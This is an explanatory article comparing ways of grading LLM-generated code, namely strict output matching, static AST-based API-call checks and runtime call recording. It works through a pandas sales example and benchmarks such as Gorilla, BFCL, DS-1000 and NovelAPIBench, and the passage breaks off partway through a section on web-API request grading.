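# Grading LLM-written code by its API calls instead of its exact output

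## What is the difference between grading code by its output and by its API calls?

Coding benchmarks measure how well large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write computer code from descriptions in ordinary language. Each benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way of marking the answers. Most benchmarks run the code and check its output, while some instead check which library functions the code calls. The same program can pass under one method and fail under the other, so a model's score depends partly on which method the benchmark uses.

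### How a coding benchmark marks an answer

A task consists of a written instruction, usually with some surrounding code. The benchmark's author also supplies their own code for the task, called the reference solution, and a set of tests. Each test pairs an input with a condition that the result must meet. The code a model writes for the task is called the candidate. The grader runs the candidate in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, and passes it only if it meets every condition.

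HumanEval, a widely used benchmark, works this way. It has 164 hand-written Python problems. Each one contains a function signature (the function's name and inputs), a short description of what the function should do, and a hidden set of tests (*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, 2026).

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. It is the k = 1 case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose an evaluator collects n candidates for a task and c of them pass. The estimate for that task is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k candidates drawn from the n all fail. With k = 1 the estimate is c/n, which the evaluator averages over all tasks. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement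 Learning* (2026) treats pass@1 as the main setting on the grounds that developers tend to inspect only one solution.

The tests themselves need checking. *ClassEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark in which models write whole classes, keeps a task only if the reference solution passes every test, the tests execute more than 90% of its statements, and the run finishes within 60 seconds. This removes tests that are simply broken, but it cannot detect tests that fail other correct programs, because only the reference solution is run.

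Benchmarks run generated code because comparing its text with the reference is a poor way to judge correctness. Measures such as CodeBLEU score how closely a candidate resembles the reference in wording and structure, but one task often has several equivalent implementations. For this reason, *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) reports similarity only as a supplement to pass@k. When a benchmark grades a candidate by running it, the way the code is written doesn't affect the grade, but the way its output is formatted can still affect it a great deal.

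### The right numbers in a different form

Take a table of three sales, which a program holds in a variable called `df`:

| region | sales |
|---|---|
| North | 10 |
| North | 20 |
| South | 40 |

The task is to find the mean sales per region. The reference solution uses pandas, a Python library for working with tables:

```python
result = df.groupby("region")["sales"].mean()
```

The code splits the rows by region, picks out the sales column and averages it within each group. It returns a Series, the pandas type for a single column of values with labels, in which North has 15 and South has 40. Candidate A differs by one argument:

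```python
result = df.groupby("region", as_index=False)["sales"].mean()
```

According to pandas' *Group by* guide, group names go into the index (the row labels) by default, and `as_index=False` puts them in an ordinary column. Candidate A therefore returns a DataFrame, the pandas type for a whole table, with one column for the region and one for the mean. The values are still 15 and 40, but the output form has changed. Output form is the container, type, column names, ordering and formatting in which a program returns its answer.

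A strict output match passes a candidate only if its output equals the reference output in value, type and layout. Candidate A fails it. For example, the pandas testing function `assert_series_equal` checks by default the values, the class of the two objects, the data type of the numbers, the index and the names. A candidate that returned a Series under the name "mean_sales" would fail on the name. One that converted the means to the integers 15 and 40 would fail on the data type, since the reference holds them as floating-point numbers. When comparing floating-point values, the function tolerates a relative difference of one part in 100,000 by default.

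In *DS-1000*, a benchmark of 1,000 data science problems from Stack Overflow, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) recognised that exact comparison can reject correct programs. Floating-point results may differ slightly from the expected answer. Some problems call for random samples, so even the reference solution can give different results on two runs. Other problems leave choices open, such as the colours of a chart. Such a task is underspecified if its instructions allow several outputs but the grader accepts only one. The task of computing mean sales per region is underspecified under a strict output match, because the instruction doesn't specify a Series. Lai and colleagues had experts write the evaluation for each problem by hand. A more general remedy is a normalised comparison, which converts both outputs to a common form before comparing them.

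### Looking at the calls

An evaluator can also grade how a program uses its library instead of grading its output. An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions, classes and methods that a library or service offers to other programs, and an API call is a call to one of them. The reference solution above makes two API calls, `groupby` and `mean`. An API check is a grading rule that passes a candidate if it makes the required API calls with acceptable arguments.

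A checker can find the calls without running anything, by parsing the source code into an abstract syntax tree (AST), in which each call, name and argument is a node. In the tree described in Python's *ast* documentation, a call node holds the function, the arguments that the programmer passed by position and the arguments passed by name. For the reference solution, the part of the tree that matters looks roughly like this:

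```text
Call: mean
└─ column "sales" of
   └─ Call: groupby
      ├─ on: df
      └─ argument: "region"
```

Candidate A produces the same tree with one extra node for `as_index=False`. If the checker treats that argument as optional, it counts the trees as matching. Other checkers work at run time and keep a call record, a log of each API call with its arguments and return values.

In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an early case for checking calls. They studied how well LLMs choose among published machine-learning models and write the code to load them. For a request to classify an image, for example, more than 40 models could do the job, and one family of them, DenseNet, comes in four configurations. They argued that with so many right answers, unit tests can hardly establish whether a candidate's call is equivalent to the reference call, so they compared the calls themselves.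 Their tasks involved one call each, which leaves little surrounding code to go wrong. The sales example is only one line long, but it has more room for error.

### Four candidates, two graders

Three more candidates bring out the differences. Candidate B drops every row with sales of 10 or less before making the same calls:

```python
result = df[df["sales"] > 10].groupby("region")["sales"].mean()
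```

That removes the first North sale, and the mean for North comes out as 20. Candidate C does the arithmetic in a plain loop and returns a correct dictionary, Python's built-in type for pairing names with values:

```python
totals, counts = {}, {}
for region, sales in zip(df["region"], df["sales"]):
    totals[region] = totals.get(region, 0) + sales
    counts[region] = counts.get(region, 0) + 1
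result = {r: totals[r] / counts[r] for r in totals}
```

Candidate D makes exactly the reference calls, throws the result away and returns an empty dictionary:

```python
df.groupby("region")["sales"].mean()
result = {}
```

A grader can be wrong about these programs in two ways. False credit means passing code that does not do the task, and missed credit means failing code that does. The table is based on a literal reading of the instruction, so any output that pairs each region with its correct mean counts as doing the task. The last column uses a simple API check that looks only for `groupby` on the region and `mean` on the sales.

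| Candidate | Result | Does the task? | Strict output match | API check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | DataFrame: North 15, South 40 | Yes | Fail (missed credit) | Pass |
| B | Series: North 20, South 40 | No | Fail | Pass (false credit) |
| C | Dictionary: North 15, South 40 | Yes | Fail (missed credit) | Fail (missed credit) |
| D | Empty dictionary | No | Fail | Pass (false credit) |

If these were a model's four attempts at the task, its pass@1 would be 0 under the strict output match and 0.75 under the API check. The correct score is 0.5, since two of the four programs do the task. These proportions apply only to this example, which includes one candidate for each kind of disagreement.

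Candidate D passes because the checker looks only for the presence of the calls. A more careful checker could catch it, because Python's syntax tree wraps a call in a separate kind of node when the program neither uses nor stores its return value. Candidate B is harder to catch by reading calls, because it makes the right calls and uses their result but passes them the wrong data.

Strict matching can also give false credit. It rejects B here only because the test table contains a sale of 10. On a table where every sale is above 10, B returns the same Series as the reference, so a benchmark with only that test would pass it. More tests reduce the risk. HumanEval+, the extended version used in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, adds roughly 764 tests to each original problem. Data science benchmarks tend to have far fewer (DS-1000 averages 1.6 per problem) because an author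 has to build a table or a trained classifier for each test input, instead of just a number or a list.

Partial credit for passing some of the tests doesn't help with differences of form either. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* reports one such measure, the average fraction of tests that a candidate passes, alongside pass@1. Under strict matching, candidate A would score zero on this measure because it returns a DataFrame on every input and so fails every test. Candidate B would pass each test whose table has no small sales, so it would score higher than A even though B is wrong and A is right.

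### Two graders, two questions

The verdicts differ because the graders check different things. A strict output match checks whether the program produced one particular object from the test inputs, while an API check looks at whether it used particular library functions in an acceptable way. Neither directly measures whether the program does what the user wanted, so either can get that wrong.

Some research aims to measure how well models use a library. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, test whether models can use functions that are new to a library or have recently changed. A candidate passes if it runs without error, calls the target function and uses it in a way that passes a comparison with the reference solution. They label programs like candidate C "bypass" and fail them, because a correct loop does not show that the model knows the new function. They acknowledge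 that their checks do not compare the program's later outputs with those of the reference, so a pass does not show that the whole program is correct. The checks may also reject valid alternative ways of using the function.

The purpose of some programs is to make an API call. When code books a room or sends a message through a web service, the request it sends matters more than any value it returns. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025) therefore runs each candidate in a controlled environment that intercepts the request before it leaves the machine, and grades the request's contents. In the sales example, the calls are only a means of getting the averages, which is why passing candidate D seems so absurd.

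An evaluator can use more than one measure. *PROBE* (2026) assesses correctness, closeness to a valid solution and code quality separately, because a solution can fail some tests and still follow a valid structure. DS-1000 combines output and API checks into one verdict. It runs tests on every problem, and for 19.4% of problems it also requires or forbids particular API calls or keywords. One reason for these extra rules is that a loop can give the right numbers but be too slow for what the user asked, while an operation on the whole column at once would be fast.

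Under such a rule, candidate C should fail even though its averages are correct. C gets a "yes" in the table only because the instruction doesn't specify a method, and A gets one only because the instruction doesn't specify an output form. Lai and colleagues created some of their problems by changing only the type of the required result, for instance from a DataFrame to a Series. If the sales task had required a Series, candidate A would be wrong, and a strict output match would correctly reject it.

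## How does a checker find the right API call in source code?

A static checker parses the candidate's source code into an abstract syntax tree (AST) without running it. Simply searching the text for "groupby" and "mean" would also match those words in comments, and would miss a function imported under another name. Most of the remaining work is giving each call in the tree a full name and a complete set of arguments, so that two spellings of the same call look the same.

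### From source text to a list of calls

The procedure looks like this in Python-like pseudocode:

```python
def api_check(source, required):
    tree = parse(source)                    # invalid syntax: fail
    names = read_imports(tree)              # {"pd": "pandas"}
    found = []
    for call in call_nodes(tree):
        function = full_name(call, names)   # "pandas.DataFrame.groupby"
        arguments = bind(call, signature(function))
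        found.append((function, arguments))
    return all(any(matches(f, r) for f in found) for r in required)
```

Suppose candidate A from the sales example arrives as a complete script:

```python
import pandas as pd
df = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
result = df.groupby("region", as_index=False)["sales"].mean()
```

The parser turns this into a tree with one import and two assignments. The tree has three call nodes, for `read_csv`, `groupby` and `mean`.

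The checker next uses the import line to find the call's full name. The script imports `pandas` as `pd`, so `pd.read_csv` becomes `pandas.read_csv`. If the script had instead contained `from pandas import read_csv as load`, the call `load("sales.csv")` would get the same full name.

Method calls are harder to resolve because `df` is a variable, and no import line shows its type. To expand `df.groupby` to `pandas.DataFrame.groupby`, the checker needs a record that `read_csv` returns a DataFrame. To resolve `mean`, it also needs the type of the grouped object that `groupby` returns. A benchmark author can supply a table of return types, or declare the type of `df` if the task provides that variable. Without these types, the checker can compare only the last part of the name, and many unrelated objects have a method called `mean`.

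The checker then binds the arguments, which means assigning each one to a parameter in the function's signature. `df.groupby("region")` and `df.groupby(by="region")` are the same call, since `by` is the first parameter. Python's standard library can bind the arguments and fill in the default values. It needs the function's signature, but it doesn't need to run the candidate. For candidate A, the result is `by="region"` and `as_index=False`, plus defaults such as `sort=True`.

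A checker may need to fill in a call's default arguments to grade it correctly. For example, `df.pivot_table(index="region", values="sales")` also computes mean sales per region, because the aggregation parameter of `pivot_table` defaults to the mean when the call doesn't set it. Once the checker has filled in that default, it can recognise the call as a correct alternative, provided the benchmark author listed `pivot_table`.

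Finally, the checker compares the calls it found with the required ones, ignoring any arguments the rule leaves out. A reasonable rule for the sales task requires a `groupby` whose `by` is either `"region"` or `["region"]`, followed by a `mean` on the sales column. Candidate A passes because the rule doesn't include `as_index`. If the rule copied every argument from the reference solution, including defaults, it would require `as_index=True` and fail candidate A for the same difference in form that a strict output match rejects.

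Tools for marking students' exercises let the teacher decide how much of a call to check. With the functions described in pythonwhat's *Checking function calls*, a teacher can require only that the student called `round`, that the student also supplied a particular argument, or that the argument also had the right value.

### Sub-tree matching in Gorilla

Patil and colleagues used a narrower version of this procedure to grade Gorilla, a model they had trained to write API calls, and several other LLMs. Their benchmark has a database of 1,645 calls that each load a published machine-learning model: 94 from Torch Hub, 626 from TensorFlow Hub and 925 from HuggingFace. For each call, they had GPT-4 write ten requests that a user might make and told it not to name the call or hint at it. The LLM being graded reads a request and writes code, and the grader works out which entry in the database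 the code calls.

Their worked example is this call:

```python
torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision:v0.10.0', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)
```

The function `torch.hub.load` fetches a model. Its first argument, `repo_or_dir`, gives the repository, and its second, `model`, gives the model's name. The grader finds the sub-tree rooted at `torch.hub.load` in the candidate's tree and looks for a database entry that matches it on three nodes: the function, the repository `pytorch/vision` and the model `densenet121`. It ignores `pretrained=True` because that argument is optional, and it doesn't compare any code outside the sub-tree.

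The arguments the grader checks depend on the hub. For TensorFlow Hub, it checks `handle`, which identifies the model to load. HuggingFace has many loading functions, and the grader requires the model's name or path for all of them except `pipeline`, which selects a model automatically when given a task. Patil and colleagues cleaned the database by hand so that every entry was one function with a list of arguments.

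A checker that ignores optional arguments can pass code that doesn't work for the task. In the paper's example, the same call with `pretrained=False` returns a network with random weights, which is useless for classifying images, but the call would still match the same database entry and pass.

The database also lets the grader sort failures into two kinds. If the candidate's call matches no entry, Patil and colleagues count it as a hallucination, meaning that the LLM has invented a tool. For example, when asked for a Torch Hub model that turns speech into text, GPT-4 named a real repository but a model, `asr`, that does not exist there. If the call matches an entry other than the right one, they count it as an error. Of the Torch Hub calls that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote without documentation, 38.7% were correct, 36.6% were hallucinations and 24.7% were errors.

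This definition of hallucination works only if the database is complete. TensorFlow Hub had 801 models in its current version, but Patil and colleagues dropped those with little documentation, which left 626. A call to one of the other 175 would count as a hallucination even though the model exists. HuggingFace hosted about 200,000 models, which made the problem serious enough that they applied the full check only to Gorilla. For every other LLM, they checked only whether it named the right domain, such as translation or image classification. Gorilla's HuggingFace score therefore measures something different from the other LLMs' scores.

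### A hundred answers checked by hand

To check whether the matching worked, Patil and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen Gorilla answers by hand. They considered it impractical to run all the generated code, because each model needs its own combination of software versions and some need an expensive graphics processor.

| Test of the 100 answers | Passed |
|---|---|
| AST match | 78 |
| Human judgement that the code calls the right API | 78 |
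| The complete code runs | 72 |

The AST match and the human evaluation rejected the same 22 answers, which is good evidence that the match finds the right call. The sample is small enough that chance could still hide some mistakes. Even if one in eight of the match's rejections were wrong, a sample of 22 would contain no wrong rejections about 5% of the time.

There is much less evidence on whether the programs worked. The human evaluation, like the AST match, checked whether the code called the right API, so agreement between them doesn't show that a program handled the result correctly. Although 72 of the programs ran, no one compared their outputs with correct ones. Patil and colleagues were also testing a metric they had designed themselves, and all 100 answers came from a single model they had trained on the same kind of data.

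They attribute the six-point gap to the code around the call. In one program, Gorilla correctly loads a model that rates the sentiment of a comment. The program then passes the model's score, a single number, to `zip()`, a Python function that pairs up the items of two sequences. A number isn't a sequence, so the program crashes.

If only 72 of the 100 programs ran, then at least six of the 78 that passed the match failed to run, which is 8% of the passes. The number is exactly six only if every program with a wrong call also failed to run, and it rises by one for each of those that ran. The number is probably higher than six, because code that loads the wrong model often runs without error, and Gorilla chose the wrong model more often than it invented one. On Torch Hub, without documentation, 33.9% of its answers called a wrong but existing entry and 7.0% were hallucinations.

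### The rules of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

Gorilla's grader mostly compares the names of models, which are either right or wrong. Functions in general also take dates, cities, quantities and free text, which can have several acceptable values. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that some of the same researchers later built for this wider case. The LLM is given a request and descriptions of the available functions, and replies with one or more calls. Checking the calls as trees lets the method scale to thousands of functions. The fourth version of the benchmark still uses an AST matcher. *Notation Matters* (2026) rates BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses, because the matcher always gives the same result for the same answer and no LLM acts as judge.

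Inspect Evals' *BFCL* page gives a sample task. A user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants to know the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The available function, `calc_binomial_probability`, requires three parameters, the integers `n` and `k` and the floating-point number `p`. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. BFCL grades this task by running the call, but the function's description has the same format as in the tasks it grades by AST, so the example can illustrate the AST rules.

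For an AST task, the benchmark author supplies a list of acceptable values for each parameter, which here would be 20 for `n`, 5 for `k` and 0.6 for `p`. Meta's developers copied the checker into Llama Stack, an open-source toolkit for building applications on LLMs, and in that code the checks run as follows:

| What the checker requires | A call that fails |
|---|---|
| The right function name | `binomial(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)` |
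| Every required parameter | `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5)` |
| No unexpected parameter | `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6, exact=True)` |
| Values of the right type | `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p="0.6")` |
| Values from the acceptable list | `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=60)` |

When a request needs several calls at once, the checker requires the right number of calls and matches them to the expected ones in any order.

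The checker allows some differences. It accepts an integer where the function expects a floating-point number, and it evaluates simple arithmetic, so `p=3/5` is fine. Before comparing strings, it converts them to lower case and removes spaces and several punctuation marks. The developers explain in a code comment that they didn't want to penalize a model for writing "April 1,2024" instead of "April 1, 2024". But the checker also removes full stops, so it treats the strings "1.5" and "15" as equal. In another comment, the developers acknowledge that it accepts a list where the function expects a tuple, a similar Python container.

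In other places the checker is stricter than Python. The parser reads arguments passed by name and discards positional ones, so `calc_binomial_probability(20, 5, 0.6)`, a valid way to write the same call in Python, fails because its required parameters appear to be missing. The checker doesn't fill in defaults either. A call that leaves out an optional parameter passes only if the test's author has marked the parameter as omissible by including an empty string in its list of accepted values. If the author forgets the empty string, the checker fails every model that relies on the default.

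### Arguments with no single right value

A list of acceptable values works for the number of rolls but works badly for the text of an email, which has too many good versions to list, or for a value that depends on the result of an earlier call. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) puts placeholders in the reference for both kinds of argument. It also reports structural accuracy, which requires the right calls with the right parameter names, and exact match, which also requires identical values.

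*CONFETTI* (2025) uses an AST check similar to BFCL's but grades string values on a scale. A separate model, AlignScore, scores how well the candidate's string matches the reference string, while every other type of value is still marked right or wrong. Paraphrases can therefore get credit, but the result depends partly on another model's score, which BFCL's designers had avoided.

Another option is to compare the values with the user's request instead of a reference call. In *RGFC* (2026), a string must appear in the request and a number must match one of the numbers there. This spares the author from writing lists, but the rule is literal. In the die example, only `n=20` would pass, because the request gives the probability as 60% instead of 0.6 and spells out "five". *RGFC* also gives a function name full marks if it belongs to any registered function, even the wrong one for the request.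 This is closer to Gorilla's test for hallucinations than to its test for accuracy.

### An older approach: CodeBLEU

Researchers were already comparing syntax trees before these benchmarks, but they used them to measure how similar two whole programs were. The best-known such measure is CodeBLEU, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2020 as an adaptation of BLEU, a score for machine translation. It is a weighted sum of four parts:

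CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df

BLEU measures how many of the candidate's short sequences of tokens (words and symbols) also occur in the reference solution. BLEU_weight does the same for single tokens but gives extra weight to the programming language's keywords. Match_ast is the share of the reference's sub-trees that also occur in the candidate. Match_df is the share of the reference's data-flow links that also occur in the candidate, where each link records which variable another variable gets its value from. The four weights add up to 1 and are usually 0.25 each.

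Match_ast compares only the structure of the trees, so Ren and colleagues removed the leaves, which hold the names of variables and functions. An API check instead looks up the function's name and ignores most of the structure around it.

In the sales example, replacing `mean` with `sum` in the reference solution makes the program return total sales instead of the average. Fourteen of its 15 tokens still match, and its structure and data flow are unchanged, so its CodeBLEU score with equal weights is above 0.9. Candidate A is correct but scores lower, because its extra argument adds four tokens and changes the syntax tree. Candidate C, the loop, would score much lower still. An API check that looks for `groupby` and `mean` rejects the `sum` program and accepts candidate A. But both measures wrongly penalize candidate C, because they compare the program with a particular way of writing it.

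### What the source text cannot show

BFCL's rules suit a reply that contains only a function call. A data science program has variables, chained methods and branches, which make finding the right call by reading the source much less reliable.

Variables are the most common difficulty. If a program sets `rolls = 20` and then passes `n=rolls`, the parser in Llama Stack records the value of `n` as the text "rolls" and the checker rejects it as the wrong type. pythonwhat has the same problem when it compares arguments as text, so it fails a student who stores 2.718282 and 3 in variables and calls `round(val, dig)`. It can instead evaluate the argument expressions in both the student's program and the solution and compare the results, but that involves running code. A static checker can trace `rolls` back to the line that sets it to 20, but this doesn't work if the program reads the number from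 a file.

The type of an object can be equally hard to establish. In candidate A, the checker could identify `df` from the call to `read_csv`. If `df` comes from a helper function or a dictionary, the checker has to follow it through the program, and in Python the type may depend on the input. BFCL's parser doesn't attempt this. Given the right-hand side of candidate A's last line, it would record a call named `mean` with no arguments. It would omit the `groupby`, because it stops tracing a chain of names back when it reaches something that isn't a plain name.

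Programs can also choose which function to call while they run. In pandas, `df.groupby("region")["sales"].agg("mean")` gives the same averages as the reference solution, but the syntax tree contains only the string `"mean"`, not a call to `mean`. The checker's author can add a rule for this case, but no rule on the source text can identify the function in `agg(how)` when the value of `how` comes from a settings file. A tracer can identify it by monitoring the program as it runs. The Python tracer in *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) records the full name of each function the program calls.

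A call may also be present in the source and never run:

```python
def averages(table):
    return table.groupby("region")["sales"].mean()

result = {}
```

A checker that collects every call node will pass this program because both required calls are in the tree, even though nothing calls `averages`. A checker can easily detect a function that no other line mentions. It is harder to tell whether a call inside a conditional branch will run, because the branch may execute only for certain inputs. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no checker can decide, for every possible program, whether a given line will ever run.

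Even a call that does run may contribute nothing to the answer. Candidate D discards its result, which is visible in the tree because the call stands alone as a statement. A small change hides it:

```python
unused = df.groupby("region")["sales"].mean()
result = {}
```

To catch this version, the checker has to follow the value from `unused` and find that it never reaches `result`. Compilers routinely do this kind of data-flow analysis, but it gets less precise as values pass through lists, functions and branches.

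The same analysis can trace backwards from a call to the data it receives, as checking candidate B requires. B removes the small sales before grouping. A checker could catch this by requiring `groupby` to act directly on `df`, but that rule would also reject a program that computes the right averages after selecting the two columns it needs, with `df[["region", "sales"]].groupby("region")`. To reject only B, the checker must encode the fact that selecting columns leaves these averages unchanged while dropping rows may change them. It would need similar information about every other operation that might come before the call.

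## What does recording the calls at run time add?

To reject candidate B by reading its source, a checker needs a rule for every operation that might come before the call. A grader that runs the program doesn't need those rules, because the program fills in a call record as it runs, and that record shows that `mean` returned 20 for North instead of 15.

### Wrapping a library function

Python lets a program replace a library's function while it is running, a technique called monkey patching. The grader puts a wrapper in the function's place. The wrapper passes the arguments to the original function, logs the call and hands back the result, so the candidate behaves as it would have done anyway. For the sales example, the grader could run this first:

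```python
from pandas import DataFrame
from pandas.core.groupby import GroupBy

record = []

def watch(owner, name):
    original = getattr(owner, name)
    def wrapper(*args, **kwargs):
        value = original(*args, **kwargs)
        record.append((name, args, kwargs, value))
        return value
    setattr(owner, name, wrapper)

watch(DataFrame, "groupby")
watch(GroupBy, "mean")
```

After the reference solution runs, the record has two entries. The first shows `groupby` with the table and the argument `"region"`, and the second shows `mean` with the Series of averages that it returned.

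Recording calls at run time gives the grader information that is hard to get from source text. The wrapper is on the method, so the grader doesn't have to work out the type of `df`. The record contains the arguments' values, even if the program read them from a file. It omits API calls inside functions that the program defines but never runs. When `how` is `"mean"`, running `agg(how)` records a call to `mean`, because pandas looks up that method and calls it.

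The record also includes calls the library makes to its own functions. `pivot_table` groups and averages internally, so the grouping and averaging calls both appear even if the benchmark author never thought of `pivot_table`. That helps here, but to identify which functions the candidate called directly, a grader has to check where each call came from.

Software testers use the same technique to find bugs. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) presents PyMOP, a tool that checks a project's API calls against 73 rules of correct use while its tests run. One rule forbids using `os.access` to check whether the user may read a file and then opening it with `open`, because an attacker could swap the file between the two calls. In one project the two calls were in different functions, so a static checker would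 have had to follow the file from one function to the other. PyMOP sorts calls by the file they act on, so it doesn't raise an alarm when a program checks one file and opens another. A grader needs similar sorting to confirm that `mean` acted on the groups that `groupby` made.

### Calls that a wrapper misses

A simple wrapper doesn't see everything. Shen and colleagues compared three ways of inserting their monitors into open-source projects and counted the rule violations that each one detected:

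| Method | Violations detected |
|---|---|
| Monkey patching alone | 742 |
| Monkey patching and rewriting the syntax tree | 4,932 |
| Monkey patching and patching at the level of C | 5,813 |

Python doesn't normally allow a program to replace the methods of built-in types such as lists and dictionaries, which are written in C. This restriction matters a lot for PyMOP because 55 of its 73 rules concern Python itself. A benchmark about pandas would probably be affected much less, because pandas defines methods such as `groupby` in Python.

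The monitor also has to start early enough. PyMOP missed some violations that other tools found, always because the calls happened before it loaded. Similarly, a grader can miss calls to plain functions. If a program runs `from library import f` before the grader installs its wrapper, `f` still refers to the original function, so the grader doesn't record calls to it.

Monitoring also slows programs down. With all 73 rules active, PyMOP's fastest algorithm made the median project's tests take 5.8 times as long. A grader that monitors only one or two functions should slow a program down far less.

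### The tasks in NovelAPIBench

Liu and colleagues built NovelAPIBench around a record of the calls made at run time. For each library, they compared the last release before December 2023 with a recent one and listed the functions, classes and methods that were new or had different parameters. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote tasks that each centre on one of these, called the target API. The tested model gets a description that doesn't name the target API and some code to complete.

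Each model has its own set of tasks. A set includes a task only if the model failed it three times without documentation and GPT-5-mini solved it at least once in three attempts with documentation. The main set is for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 1,670 tasks on 856 APIs from 20 libraries.

In one task, the program must create a 101-coefficient audio filter that removes high frequencies, then print the filter's type, shape and first eight coefficients. The target API is a new function in the diffusers library, and the reference solution in effect calls `kaiser_sinc_filter1d(cutoff=0.25, half_width=0.05, kernel_size=101)`.

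### How the monitor grades a completion

The test harness, which is the code that runs and grades the model's completion, works in four steps:

1. It replaces the target API with a monitored version at every path where the library exposes it. If the target is a class, the harness substitutes a subclass, so that type checks elsewhere in the program still succeed.
2. It runs the code supplied with the task and then clears the record. Otherwise a call in the supplied code could earn credit for the model.
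3. It runs the completion, which fails if it crashes or never calls the target API.
4. It compares the completion's calls with those of the reference solution. Every reference call needs a match.

To decide what counts as a match, Liu and colleagues ran each reference solution four times with different random seeds and kept only the parts of the record that stayed the same. If a function returns an array of random numbers, for instance, the harness would check only its shape, because the values change between runs. This handles the random results that Lai and colleagues encountered in DS-1000.

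The harness stores each return value as a fingerprint made up of its type, shape, numeric data type (dtype) and checksum. A checksum is a short value calculated from the contents that almost always changes if they do. For the audio filter, the fingerprint records a PyTorch tensor (an array of numbers) with shape 101, 32-bit floating-point values and a checksum. The harness ignores the printed text, so a completion that prints the coefficients in another layout still passes.

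The harness also calls the target API itself on other inputs and tests the results, using only checks that a dummy function could not pass. For the audio filter, it builds a second filter with 201 coefficients. These checks confirm that the library works, but they provide no evidence about the model's code.

### When the return value is uninformative

Many calls return nothing useful to compare. A function may return `None`, and a class constructor returns an object whose contents are hard to summarise. In these cases the harness compares the arguments. It fills in defaults and ignores differences between numeric types. For free text it checks only that the argument is a string, so any wording passes.

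Liu and colleagues report how often they used each comparison in the pool of 2,124 tasks from which they selected the final sets:

| What the harness compares | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Return values | 44.8% |
| Arguments | 42.1% |
| Only whether the call (or subclassing) took place | 13.1% |

Comparing return values is the strongest of the three checks, because a return value depends on everything that went into the call, including data prepared several lines earlier. Comparing arguments can miss an error in the object that a method acts on. For the last group, about 278 tasks, the harness checks only that the program ran and used the target API at some point.

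Even so, running the code makes a large difference. Liu and colleagues also searched the syntax tree of each completion for a call to the target API. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the full documentation, 89.6% of its completions contained the call but only 71.4% passed. A checker that looked only for the function's name would have passed an extra 18% of completions.

A better static checker would have caught some of those errors. In one failed completion, the model called SciPy's `black_tophat` with an `axis` parameter that isn't in the function's signature. Other errors are much easier to find by running the program. In another completion, a pandas function ran correctly and returned a set, but the program then crashed when it tried to use the set to select columns from a table.

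### Why NovelAPIBench doesn't compare final outputs

Liu and colleagues explain that their tasks have no common output interface. One program produces an audio filter, another adds a column to a table and another sets up a component of a web service, so no single comparison would work for all of them. Random behaviour and small numerical differences between computers also make outputs harder to compare.

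A pass therefore doesn't show that the whole program is correct, and this matters more in longer programs. The missing code has a median of three lines and three function calls in the easy tasks, and 15 lines and nine calls in the hard tasks, where the monitor doesn't watch most of the calls. One hard task uses the audio filter to shrink recordings by keeping every fourth sample. A completion that built the right filter but kept every third sample would pass, provided it ran.

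The check can also reject valid alternative uses of the API, but it is hard to tell how often. Liu and colleagues removed 299 tasks that GPT-5-mini couldn't pass in three attempts with full documentation. The check may have been too strict on some of these, so the problem is probably less common in the remaining tasks. Three reviewers rated 50 tasks on whether a correct implementation would pass, and gave an average of 4.66 out of 5. But their ratings agreed no better than chance, so the average is weak evidence.

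### Bypassing the target API

Some completions reimplement an operation instead of calling the API for it, as candidate C does in the sales example. Liu and colleagues studied how fine-tuning, or further training on example solutions, affects this. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on tasks and solutions alone. For another, they used a method called RAFT, which adds documentation for the relevant function and for irrelevant ones. They then gave the models documentation and tested them on 348 tasks whose target APIs had not appeared in training.

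The untuned model bypassed the target API in 24 tasks (6.9%), while each fine-tuned model did so in one (0.3%). In one example, the target was a function in the DeepChem library that removes a group of fields from a dictionary and returns them. The untuned model wrote a loop to remove the fields and failed. The model trained on solutions alone imported the function and passed.

Six of the 24 bypasses defined a new function with the same name as the target. A static checker that matches only names would count a call to this replacement as a call to the library. The monitor does not count it, because it wraps the library's own function, which the replacement never calls.

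Pass@1 rose from 71.3% to 82.8% with the first kind of training and to 85.3% with RAFT. Most of the improvement came from fixing failures other than bypasses, since the first model solved 57 of the 100 tasks that the untuned model had failed, and at most 24 of those failures can have been bypasses. However, the harness never checked whether the hand-written code worked. If some of it did, part of the rise in pass@1 came from the model solving tasks differently, rather than solving tasks it couldn't solve before.

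### When the call is the output

A correct call is much closer to a correct program when the program's purpose is to send a request. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* introduces WAPIIBench, which has 395 tasks, one for each operation offered by the web services Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. The model writes JavaScript that uses Axios, a library for sending web requests.

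One task is to create a calendar named "Example Calendar" in the Los Angeles time zone. The grader intercepts the request and expects this configuration, shown in simplified form:

| Part of the request | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Method | POST (send new data) |
| Address | The calendars address of the Google Calendar service |
| `summary` | "Example Calendar" |
| `timeZone` | "America/Los_Angeles" |

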